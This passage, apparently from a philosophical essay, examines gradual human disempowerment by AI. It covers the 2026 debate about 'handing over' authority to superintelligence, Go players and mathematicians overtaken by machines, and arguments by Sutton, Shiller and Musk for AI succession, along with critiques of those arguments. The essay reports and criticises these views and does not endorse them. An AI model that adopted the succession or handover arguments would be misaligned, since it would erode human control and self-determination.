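- **Felt control:** does it seem to Denise that she is running her life?
- **The power to change the outcome:** if she wanted something else, would she get it?
- **The ability to leave:** could she give up the system and still manage?

In the first year, she passes all three tests. She reads the systems' suggestions, overrules a few, and could go back to her doctor and her building society at any time. She often defers to the systems, but *Who's in Charge?* rightly distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Most of us already defer to doctors when we take the tablets they prescribe without reading the trials.

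Fifteen years later, nobody has forced Denise to do anything, but her situation might look like this:

| Decision | Does she feel in control? | Could she change the outcome? | Could she leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes, she approves every change | She can refuse a drug, but nobody offers another treatment | No, every clinic uses the system |
| Savings | Yes, she sets the goals | She can choose among the plans the system offers | Only by keeping cash, which loses value |
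| Vote | Yes, she signs the ballot | She can alter it, but machines draft and interpret the laws | Yes, but she no longer follows politics well enough to vote without help |

Feeling in control is the least reliable test. Some buttons at pedestrian crossings do nothing at busy times, yet people who press them feel that they have stopped the traffic. People can also have control without feeling it, as when an anxious person wrongly believes that nothing she does makes any difference.

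One ballot hardly ever decides an election, so if the test is whether Denise's own vote could change the outcome, she would have failed it before the machines came. It makes more sense to ask whether people like her could change things if they acted together. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly define the influence that matters as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

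Even an accurate ballot could weaken that collective power. The record describes Denise's past, but she might have changed her mind in an argument with her sister over dinner. If everyone's system voted from the record, the sisters would have less reason to argue, and politicians would have less reason to talk to either of them.

People can lose the ability to leave without anyone deciding to take it away. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to machines. People get out of practice, and eventually they can no longer contest what the machines decide. Denise loses the ability to leave when the last doctor who could have treated her without the system retires.

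People can be unable to leave a system and still be the authors of their own lives. Few people in Leeds could manage without electricity, but they decide what to use it for. Their authorship is in real danger when they can't leave a system that also makes their choices, and can't change those choices even by acting together. Denise would feel in control the whole time, so asking her how she felt would not settle whether she had lost authorship.

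People can remain subjects of their own lives while others make the decisions, if they knowingly agreed to that. A monk who takes a vow of obedience knows what he is giving up, and the vow is itself a choice about his life, perhaps the largest he will ever make. Denise could have made a similar choice by agreeing to all of it in advance, but she only agreed to a blood pressure app.

### The argument of November 2026

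In November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should deliberately hand over its future. The writer Ruxandra Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published *Handing over humanity* (2026), in which she reports that many people in the city regarded a "handover", meaning rule by a benevolent AI, as one of the better outcomes. A man building AI at one of the big companies told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

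Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned. Alexander's proposal depends mostly on that condition, since asking a machine to arrange the world is only as safe as the earlier test of its alignment is reliable.

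Two weeks later, the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Some employees there reportedly believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Amodei had once described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic.

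Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek report, describes his view that no gain in efficiency or safety is worth losing self-determination or legitimate government. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient. He argued that Axios had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story.

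Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was reasonable to infer that Amodei supported a handover, based on his writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, added that no AI company has a better plan than a handover, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

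Amodei's private beliefs matter less here than whether his distinction between AI that does tasks and AI that governs can hold. Every system Denise uses completes a task, and none of them governs her. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control of society by automating millions of such tasks, each of them worth automating, without anyone proposing that AI should govern. Amodei partly admits this, because he said it may be right to slow or stop some automation, especially when AI helps to build its own successors. His critics at other companies have the same problem, since they sell systems that do the same tasks.

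Castro quotes Harari, whose greatest fear is a world that still has "clouds and trees and cats" but where no human understands the finance, politics or science. That could happen under any of these companies' stated policies.

### Living well without being needed

Nick Bostrom gives the most thorough optimistic answer in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that machines are safe and everyone shares the benefits, and asks what would be left for people to do. Losing paid work is the easier problem, because people could still cook, exercise and bring up children. But if a pill could keep you fit, and a robot cooked better than you and was more patient with your toddler, most effort would lose its practical point.

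Bostrom thinks people could still live very well. They could feel far more pleasure than we do, have richer experiences, and pursue activities for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. A machine could drop a golf ball into the hole, but once a golfer has adopted the goal of getting it there with a club, she needs to swing. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. If a father wants his daughter to sing at his birthday, a machine can't do it for her, no matter how well it sings.

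But machines could weaken these purposes too. The talk *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* argues that the main danger is tools that "serve human interests too well", because they would erode people's reliance on each other. A father with an endlessly attentive AI companion might care less about whether his daughter came to the party. Artificial purposes are also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who had never attempted speedruns of the game *Pokémon Blue* but set a world record in a software-assisted category after prompting Claude for a couple of days. Players can ban such help, as chess tournaments do, so this is more a nuisance than a refutation. Bostrom is probably right that many people would find enough to do.

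People in the utopia still wouldn't control every part of their lives. They could decide how to spend each afternoon, but whether that life continued would depend on the machines that maintained the utopia. Bostrom assumes that this would go well. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would continue to, since a society that doesn't need its members has one less reason to look after them.

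### The word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that people are already giving up part of what makes them human by the way they talk about machines. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls challenging the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference to explain how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. A superhuman being ought to be more than human, but these systems exceed us in one ability and lack most of the others. In her view, people who accept the label are therefore accepting a picture of themselves as slow problem-solvers.

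Bengio could reply that "superhuman" only means better than people at some task. A crane is superhuman at lifting, and nobody thinks less of weightlifters because of it. His warnings about losing control depend on what the systems can do, regardless of whether they feel anything. Vallor agrees that the systems are dangerous and need better governance, so they disagree mainly about the word, and she offers little evidence that it has changed how people see themselves. Her remark that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI seems harder to defend after the breakthroughs in mathematics that Mills reported, though her argument never depended on machines being bad at mathematics.

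Her argument is more persuasive about decisions than about lifting. Anyone who calls Denise's choices "better" because a system made them is judging those choices only by their results. That seems right for blood pressure tablets but wrong for a vote, if part of the point of voting is that Denise works out what sort of town she wants to live in and can defend her answer to her neighbours. A system that fills in her ballot more accurately hasn't done that, so she would have a good reason to go on voting by herself, even if she did it badly.

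## How have people reacted so far to machines that surpass them?

The closest real cases to the arrival of superintelligence are those of professional Go players and mathematicians, who have described what it was like when machines overtook them. Go players have had ten years to decide whether to keep doing something that machines do better, and mathematicians have faced the same question since the summer of 2026. Neither group has met a superintelligence. The programs that overtook them were built for particular tasks or ran under other people's control, and a player or mathematician could still have a life outside work that the programs hadn't affected.

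### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. Lee had turned professional at 12 and won 14 major international titles (Lee Yoon-seo, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*, Korea Herald, 2026). He retired in 2019, telling the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AI had, in a sense, "meant my entire world was collapsing".

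Lee gave a fuller explanation to the Korean journalist Yeon (2026), in *I Too Lost My Job to AI*. He had learned Go as an art, and he thinks art should have no correct answers. Once the programs were stronger than any human, players were in effect studying with the answer sheet in front of them. He had wanted to advance the game and inspire people by showing them a way forward. He could hardly do that while struggling to understand a machine, so being a Go player lost its meaning for him. His loss was narrower than the one Lear describes among the Crow, because Lee could still play Go and win tournaments, even though he could no longer lead the game.

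In the same interview he said he would certainly play AlphaGo again. He considers it an honour to have been the first, and his main regret is that he knew so little about AI and prepared so badly. Since retiring he has lectured, designed board games and taught at a university, and he says he is still looking for his main occupation. In October 2026 he presented a five-episode television series called *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he washes skyscraper windows and delivers yogurt drinks because AI can't do those jobs yet.

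A man who felt that his world was collapsing now jokes about it on television. His good humour in 2026 is weak evidence of how he felt in 2019, since people often describe a loss cheerfully once they have had years to turn it into a story. But it does show that such an experience need not last.

Most professional Go players kept playing after programs surpassed them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded play more often, and their new moves tended to be better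 than new moves had been before.

The researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where memorised computer lines help most. They tested whether players were just copying, but the data don't show whether anyone got better at the fighting in the middle of the game. The data also don't show how players felt, and players who quit drop out of them. Lee has no moves in the data after 2019, for example, so the improvement partly reflects who kept playing.

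By 2026, professional Go players were training every day with programs such as KataGo and copying their moves instead of developing a style of their own, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. The world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37 percent of the time. Lee told the Korean journalist Jang (2026), in *The More You Use AI, the More New 'Human Moves' Appear*, that he and Shin were as far apart as heaven and earth, and that Go proves people improve quickly when they learn from AI. But in a lecture that the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in *Top Players Use AI Well* (2026), Lee said that AI had widened the gap between the best players and the rest.

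In July 2026 Shin beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called this a surprising and encouraging sign of human capabilities. According to *World Number One Beats AI with Two Stones* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Guancha, Shin started with a two-stone handicap, which the computer estimated gave him a 99 percent chance of winning. He also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to answer every move within 20 seconds. Even so, people in the Go world had thought he would be doing well to win one game. Ten years earlier, Lee had played AlphaGo on equal terms, and many people had expected him to win. By 2026 the public accepted a win on much easier terms as a human victory and could still enjoy it.

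Lee and Shin may have reacted so differently because they wanted different things from the game. A player who wants to beat other people can keep doing so however strong the machines become, just as sprinters still race each other although cars are faster. But one who wants to discover what nobody has seen before has to compete with the machines too.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians are mostly in Lee's position. The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, points out that Go is a contest between people, whereas mathematics is cumulative, so a theorem that a machine has proved stays proved. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. Levent Alpöge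 of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of the problems, on 20 November.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, while a doctoral student might spend four years on a problem like that. The paper very roughly prices the computing at 100 to 1,000 dollars per result.

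In djbinder's view, most mathematicians were left "shocked and disoriented", though he didn't survey them. In earlier interviews for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress in July 2026 and was surprised to find many of them optimistic about their own work. AI had solved several well-known problems by then, but the October and November results were still to come.

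Two winners of that summer's Fields Medals, among the highest honours in mathematics, disagreed about the future of their profession at the same press conference. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, did not think the profession would survive in its present form. He told the reporter that AI would "very shortly" become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. Yu Deng expected mathematicians to supply the theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details. He thought mathematicians would change their minds about which details were technical as AI improved, but that "the joy we get from studying math will not change".

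Jordan Ellenberg had made a similar argument in *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014). In his view, work that once counted as research becomes mere computation as soon as a laptop can do it, and mathematicians move on, "like action heroes outracing a fireball". This is a good description of what happened after pocket calculators and computer algebra. But mathematicians can only move on if there is still work that machines can't do, and Ellenberg himself made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers. Tsimerman noted that people had first said AI would never do mathematics, then that it would do contest problems but never research, and he saw no reason why inventing new theories should be different.

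Another defence of doing mathematics doesn't require people to stay ahead of machines. In a lecture at the congress, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, listed several reasons for doing it, including solving problems, understanding the world and building a community. Until recently these went together, because anyone who solved a hard problem usually understood it and could teach others, but AI can separate them. Tao thought mathematicians were very close to having a major theorem that had been proved and checked but that no human could explain.

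If understanding matters most, people might even welcome a machine that solves everything. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks mathematicians there would be "unbelievably excited" and would immediately start asking questions. His first example was how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question that now has an answer.

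Litt is right that people can want to understand a proof that somebody else found, since most students of mathematics never do anything else. But the library he describes has very good guides, whereas only ten of the proofs OpenAI released in October came with the prompts behind them and a summary of what the model had tried. Readers also have to care enough to use such a library. In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston described how, early in his career, he had proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but had done much less to explain the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the area, and the subfield died out. One person had removed the reason for people to work on it together, and Timothy Gowers worries that AI could do the same to nearly all of mathematics, leaving a vast literature that no community understands.

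By September there were signs that mathematicians' habits had begun to change. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Tao as saying that AI was mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that somebody was working on a problem could set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project had developed. Mathematicians therefore had a reason not to share promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. If a world is made of shared practices, this change comes closer to ending one than any of the proofs do.

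After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, jokingly compared this to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those identities. But Hardy could invite Ramanujan to Cambridge and work with him for years, which nobody can do with 372 papers released at once. Aaronson takes the underlying worry more seriously. He thinks mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in those papers if they understood them, and gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject.

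Their reactions probably also depend on how much they have to lose. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University observed that people early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. A Fields medallist is secure enough to be curious about what comes next, but a student who had hoped to make her name with a theorem may have lost the career she was training for. David Bessis, a mathematician and author, doesn't believe the old way of doing mathematics can survive. He can't say what will replace it, but he expects that "something will emerge" because people will still want to understand. His attitude is close to what Lear calls radical hope.

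### The people who build the machines

The engineers who build machines that surpass people saw them coming earlier than most. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that in mid-2023 his project produced the first results that convinced him the company could train models to reason on a large scale. He and a colleague stayed in the office that night, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetimes. They were wondering how to alert people rather than thinking about products or scores.

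Three years later he calls for extreme caution. He warns that no one is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he wants people to find a way to "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human" when AI can do most tasks. But he also writes that he is deeply hopeful about new therapies and material abundance. OpenAI is still trying to build an automated AI researcher because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

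Pachocki describes a sobering night followed by a sense of responsibility. His world carried on and he went to work the next day, so his experience was not quite the catastrophe Žižek has in mind. O'Sullivan would suspect that such essays serve OpenAI, but Pachocki does ask for safety rules that outsiders would enforce, which would restrict OpenAI too.

Pachocki's colleagues and rivals have reacted in other ways. *Welcoming a Future of Deep Disempowerment* (2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic, resigned in the same week that Pachocki published his essay. Coxon said his colleagues believed the next year or two would be decisive for humanity. The article also recalls a 2025 interview in which the Financial Times asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he felt threatened by a world where humans are no longer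 the cleverest. Altman replied that he didn't think he was smarter than o3, then the company's newest model, and that he wasn't worried at all. Altman and Pachocki reported very different feelings, though both were leaders at OpenAI and knew its technology well.

The economist Tyler Cowen has an answer to people like Altman. He wrote that he could no longer really trust anyone who didn't feel at least a little demoralised by recent progress in AI. Some calm people may indeed not have understood what is happening. But treating his remark as a general rule means dismissing anyone who reports a different experience, which is also the flaw in Žižek's "cannot but". Cowen's own feelings are mixed. He says the best models are better economists than he is, and that he is relieved not to have to bother his colleagues so often.

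### The public

Mathematicians and engineers are a tiny and unusual part of humanity, and researchers who have tried to measure how everyone else feels have had very uneven results. The most alarming figures come from a 2024 questionnaire study of existential anxiety about AI by Joud Alkhalifah and colleagues. Of their 300 participants, 96 percent expressed a fear of death in connection with AI, 92.7 percent felt anxious about meaninglessness, and 79 percent reported a sense of emptiness. The sample was small and not random, and such high agreement probably owes more to how the questions were asked than to nearly universal dread.

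Larger surveys found milder reactions. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a mid-2025 YouGov poll, 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither question distinguishes a passing worry from fear that keeps someone awake.

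Many people also expect the world to end for reasons unrelated to computers. In a 2022 Pew survey of more than 10,000 Americans, 39 percent said that humanity was living in the end times. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues studied such beliefs among more than 3,000 people in the United States and Canada, and found that about a third of Americans expected the world to end within their lifetime. People differed widely on how close the end was, whether humans or God would cause it, how much control they personally had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Some believers looked forward to it.

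These beliefs bear on Scheffler's conjecture that people would lose interest in much of their lives if they knew that humanity was about to end. If he is right and a third of Americans expect the end so soon, apathy should be widespread, yet they presumably take out mortgages and save for their children's education like everyone else. Scheffler could reply that many of them expect God's kingdom afterwards, or that they only half believe what they tell a pollster. Both replies seem reasonable. If people only half believe what they tell pollsters, the number who say they fear superintelligence is also a poor guide to how they would feel if it arrived.

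### Do people get used to it?

Altman made the best-known case for habituation in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025). By "Singularity" he meant roughly what Vinge did. He thought it had already begun and would feel much less strange than it sounds, because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". For example, people who were amazed that AI could write a good paragraph soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

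Altman also forecast that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. The experience of Go players supports his view of how people adjust, since they went from grief to daily training and handicap matches within ten years. Mathematicians have had much less time. In July 2025 AI matched the best secondary-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 16 months later it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A new kind of result might have arrived before mathematicians had got used to the last one. Pachocki's essay suggests that knowing these systems well does not always make people calmer about them.

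In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect a gentle transition. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Someone invents a method, companies build products with it, and then people and organisations slowly learn to use the products. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that however quickly AI improves in the laboratory, its effects can spread only as fast as institutions can change, so people should have time to adapt and stay in control.

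The events in mathematics are compatible with this. A proof needs no clinical trial, building permit or customer, so nothing slowed the machines down there. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, and most people's lives went on as before. But slow adoption protects people's jobs and routines much better than it protects their reasons for doing things. Lee still had tournaments, opponents and a salary when he lost heart. The important change for him was that the program existed, which he knew from the day it beat him. If people can lose their sense of meaning this quickly, the slow spread of AI through the economy may not save many of them from the kind of loss he described.

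Go adapted as a profession partly because younger players took over from players like Lee, not only because individual players got used to the machines. Shin Jin-seo, for example, was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee, and he has spent nearly all of his adult career with programs that he can't beat on equal terms. This turnover takes at least ten years or so. If machines overtook people at nearly everything within two or three years, almost everyone who lived through it would have grown up in the old world, with no younger generation yet to whom the new one seemed normal.

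## If it would feel like a catastrophe, would it be one?

People who grew up before superintelligence might grieve for the old world all their lives, while their grandchildren might never miss it. Both reactions could be sincere, so we can't judge whether the change was good from the sincerity of people's feelings about it.

Grief mostly shows what people were attached to. Some prisoners miss prison after thirty years inside, but that doesn't mean releasing them was a mistake. Dread comes before the event, so it is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, uses the term "existential mood" for a public mood that depends on whether people assume that humans could go extinct, how likely they think it is and how soon they think it could happen. For nearly all of Western history, according to Torres, practically everyone believed that humanity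 was indestructible. That belief was false, but because people held it, they didn't dread extinction.

People also dread futures in which nobody dies. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans about outcomes that AI companies describe as success. Sixty-five percent opposed a world without work, 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58 percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

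Some of these answers may rest on mistakes about what such a life would be like. A man who opposes a world without work may be imagining poverty, and might change his mind if he still had an income. But 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and someone can want that without predicting how machine rule would feel. She may think that machines have no right to govern her even if she would enjoy it. Her refusal also matters even if her predictions are wrong. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who says no, even if the patient would be grateful afterwards.

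### Deciding before and judging after

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why imagination is a poor guide to changes of this size. She opens with an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you that their lives have a new sense of purpose that a mere human couldn't understand. You have to decide without knowing what being a vampire is like, and you can't change back.

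Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it, as eating a durian for the first time does. She calls it personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. Having a first child is often both.

The combination makes it hard to choose rationally in the usual way, which is to estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply by how likely it is, and add up the results. Suppose Marta, who loves being alone with her thoughts, is considering whether to join a shared mind. She scores it 2 out of 10 by her present standards, but would score it 9 by the standards she would have after joining. She can't rely on the 2, because she has never been part of a shared mind, and she has no neutral standard for deciding whether the 2 or the 9 should count. Roden's impasse about evaluating posthumans is a similar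 problem for a whole society.

Marta could ask people who have already joined. But if joining rewires people's preferences, their approval may only show that the rewiring worked. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) gives a reason for caution even when nobody's mind has been tampered with. She discusses a case of Parfit's in which a 14-year-old girl has a baby. Years later the mother is glad she did, because she loves this particular child. Her gladness is reasonable, but it would still have been better to wait. Posthumans would likewise have good reason to be glad of whatever produced them, but their gladness would be little evidence that their makers had chosen well.

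People who approve of a change can also be right about how it feels while its value remains in dispute. *Why They Disagree* compares the arguments of Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman about artificial companions. Huberman doesn't contest Kuyda's evidence that the companions reduce loneliness, but he disputes whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that people originally wanted.

Paul suggests that we can sometimes choose rationally by asking instead whether we want to discover what the new life is like and who we would become. This may help a prospective parent, but it is much less useful to someone who expects to be dead, or to have merged with so many others that she couldn't make the discovery herself. And Marta's curiosity can at most justify choosing for herself, not for her neighbours.

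So people's feelings before or after the change are weak evidence about its value. They still matter, because suffering is bad for the person who suffers even if it is based on a mistake. For everything else, we need arguments about the outcome.

### The case for stepping aside

Most people who argue about extinction from AI agree that it would be bad. *Why They Disagree* examined 209 conclusions about existential risk from a popular podcast and found that the speakers mainly differed over forecasts and causes. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Defenders of succession are unusual because they dispute that judgement, or at least doubt that replacement by machines would be a tragedy.

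Moravec regarded intelligent machines as our children, so in *Robot* (1999) he wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". An essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls such views a niche position with influential believers, including Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought it wrong to restrain digital minds, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta.

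Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

The fourth step is the weakest. It fits the history of humans and other animals fairly well, but the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be terrible, as Sutton recognises when he says it could turn out well or badly. He also counts augmented humans as possible successors, which makes his conclusion easier to accept but less informative.

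Sutton argues that we should welcome superintelligence, and he asks people to stop thinking as humans and take "the point of view of the universe". From there he sees a sequence from dust to stars, planets, life and finally designed beings. Humans can already produce more intelligent creatures by having children, but they do it without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers would understand what they made and could improve it deliberately. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, Sutton recommends meeting this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The contrast is doubtful for existing AI, since developers, somewhat like parents, produce these systems without knowing in detail how they work.

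Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified. Patel replied that kinship tells us very little about whether to welcome them. The Nazis were human, and nobody would be relieved to hear that future Nazis were our descendants. It matters what the successors would be like and what they would do to us. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. He also said that change should be voluntary. But if succession is inevitable, it won't be voluntary for those who object.

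### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, makes a more careful case that doesn't depend on inevitability. He assumes that we'll be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without vices like cruelty or defects like ageing. Most people accept that it's wrong to make ourselves a little richer by making future generations much worse off, even though our choices also affect who will be born, and the people who suffer from a ruined climate might not have existed under a better policy. Shiller argues that we can't consistently accept this and deny that we should make future generations much better off when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

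If so, we should prefer to create the beings with the best lives. Machines might have much better lives than humans and need less land and energy. Shiller concludes that once we can build such machines, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out killing people or forcing them to take part. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty, but calls it "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

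Shiller also answers people who think, like Žižek, that human achievements depend on human limits. He says that if limits make a life better, we can build them into machines. We could make machines that die, or that look for love and usually fail to find it because they are neurotic. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of frustration. Other people value humanity for the variety it adds. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a few small communities of humans could remain anyway.

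Shiller's argument has a gap where it moves from not harming the future to benefiting it. People born into a ruined climate could complain that we knowingly left their needs unmet. If we have ordinary children instead of blissful machines, the machines never exist, so they can't complain, and the children may have decent lives. Shiller could answer that people in the ruined climate have no clear complaint either if they would otherwise never have been born. Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1970s without agreeing on a solution.

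Shiller's condition that replacement require little sacrifice is also harder to meet than he suggests. He says the last humans need not feel anguish or loneliness, but Scheffler's infertile world suggests otherwise. Even if artificial heirs consoled other people, a couple who wanted grandchildren would lose a great deal.

Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat the paper as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions is false because together they lead to an absurd conclusion. A critic could deny that machines can be conscious, but Shiller warns that this wouldn't answer the moral question, since better science might make conscious machines plausible again.

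### Musk's bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts and prepares it for the main program. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as writing in 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was unfortunately more and more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the comparison without saying he hoped it was wrong. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

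Torres (2026) collects reactions to the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took him to mean a successor species. Musk didn't quite say that. As Arena Magazine explains, a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader, which just stops running once it has done its job. The metaphor therefore fits disempowerment at least as well as extinction. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that Musk still has concerns about AI safety.

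Even on the mild reading, Musk measures humanity's success by what the machines do afterwards. But people, unlike a bootloader, have purposes of their own, and most have never seen their lives as preparation for the machines. Musk gives no argument in the post that they should.

People who build AI may also find this kind of view comforting. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats successionist ideas as one way to relieve the tension between believing that your work is good and believing that it may end humanity. If you also think poorly of humans, their replacement seems less tragic. This is a reason to distrust cheerfulness in an AI laboratory about as much as fear elsewhere, but Shiller's mood doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

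### The case against

A reviewer of Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* in The New York Review of Books objects that transhumanists have a very impoverished conception of human life, because they see no reason for people to continue if AI can do everything people do faster and better. The same complaint applies in part to Shiller. He includes love and art among the things that machines could have, but he still treats a human life as replaceable by anything that would hold more well-being. A widower grieves for a particular person, so he would think friends who offered him a funnier and healthier wife had misunderstood his loss.

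Torres expects ordinary humans to die out under any posthuman rulers, even ones who began as people. Such rulers could include people in Silicon Valley like Sam Altman, who signed up with a company that hopes to digitise its customers' brains after they die. Torres divides the underlying programme into two steps, first creating or becoming posthumans and then letting them replace everybody else. Torres argues that anyone who accepts only the first step, which Torres calls the coexistence view, has in effect accepted the end of our species.

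That argument depends heavily on the words "in effect". A government that builds motorways knows that some people will die on them, but it doesn't want them to die, and it can add crash barriers. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, who has written hopefully about uploading minds, would probably never say in public that humans should die out. The argument is better as a warning than as a description of what these people want. They need to explain what would protect ordinary humans, because goodwill among the first posthumans may not last.

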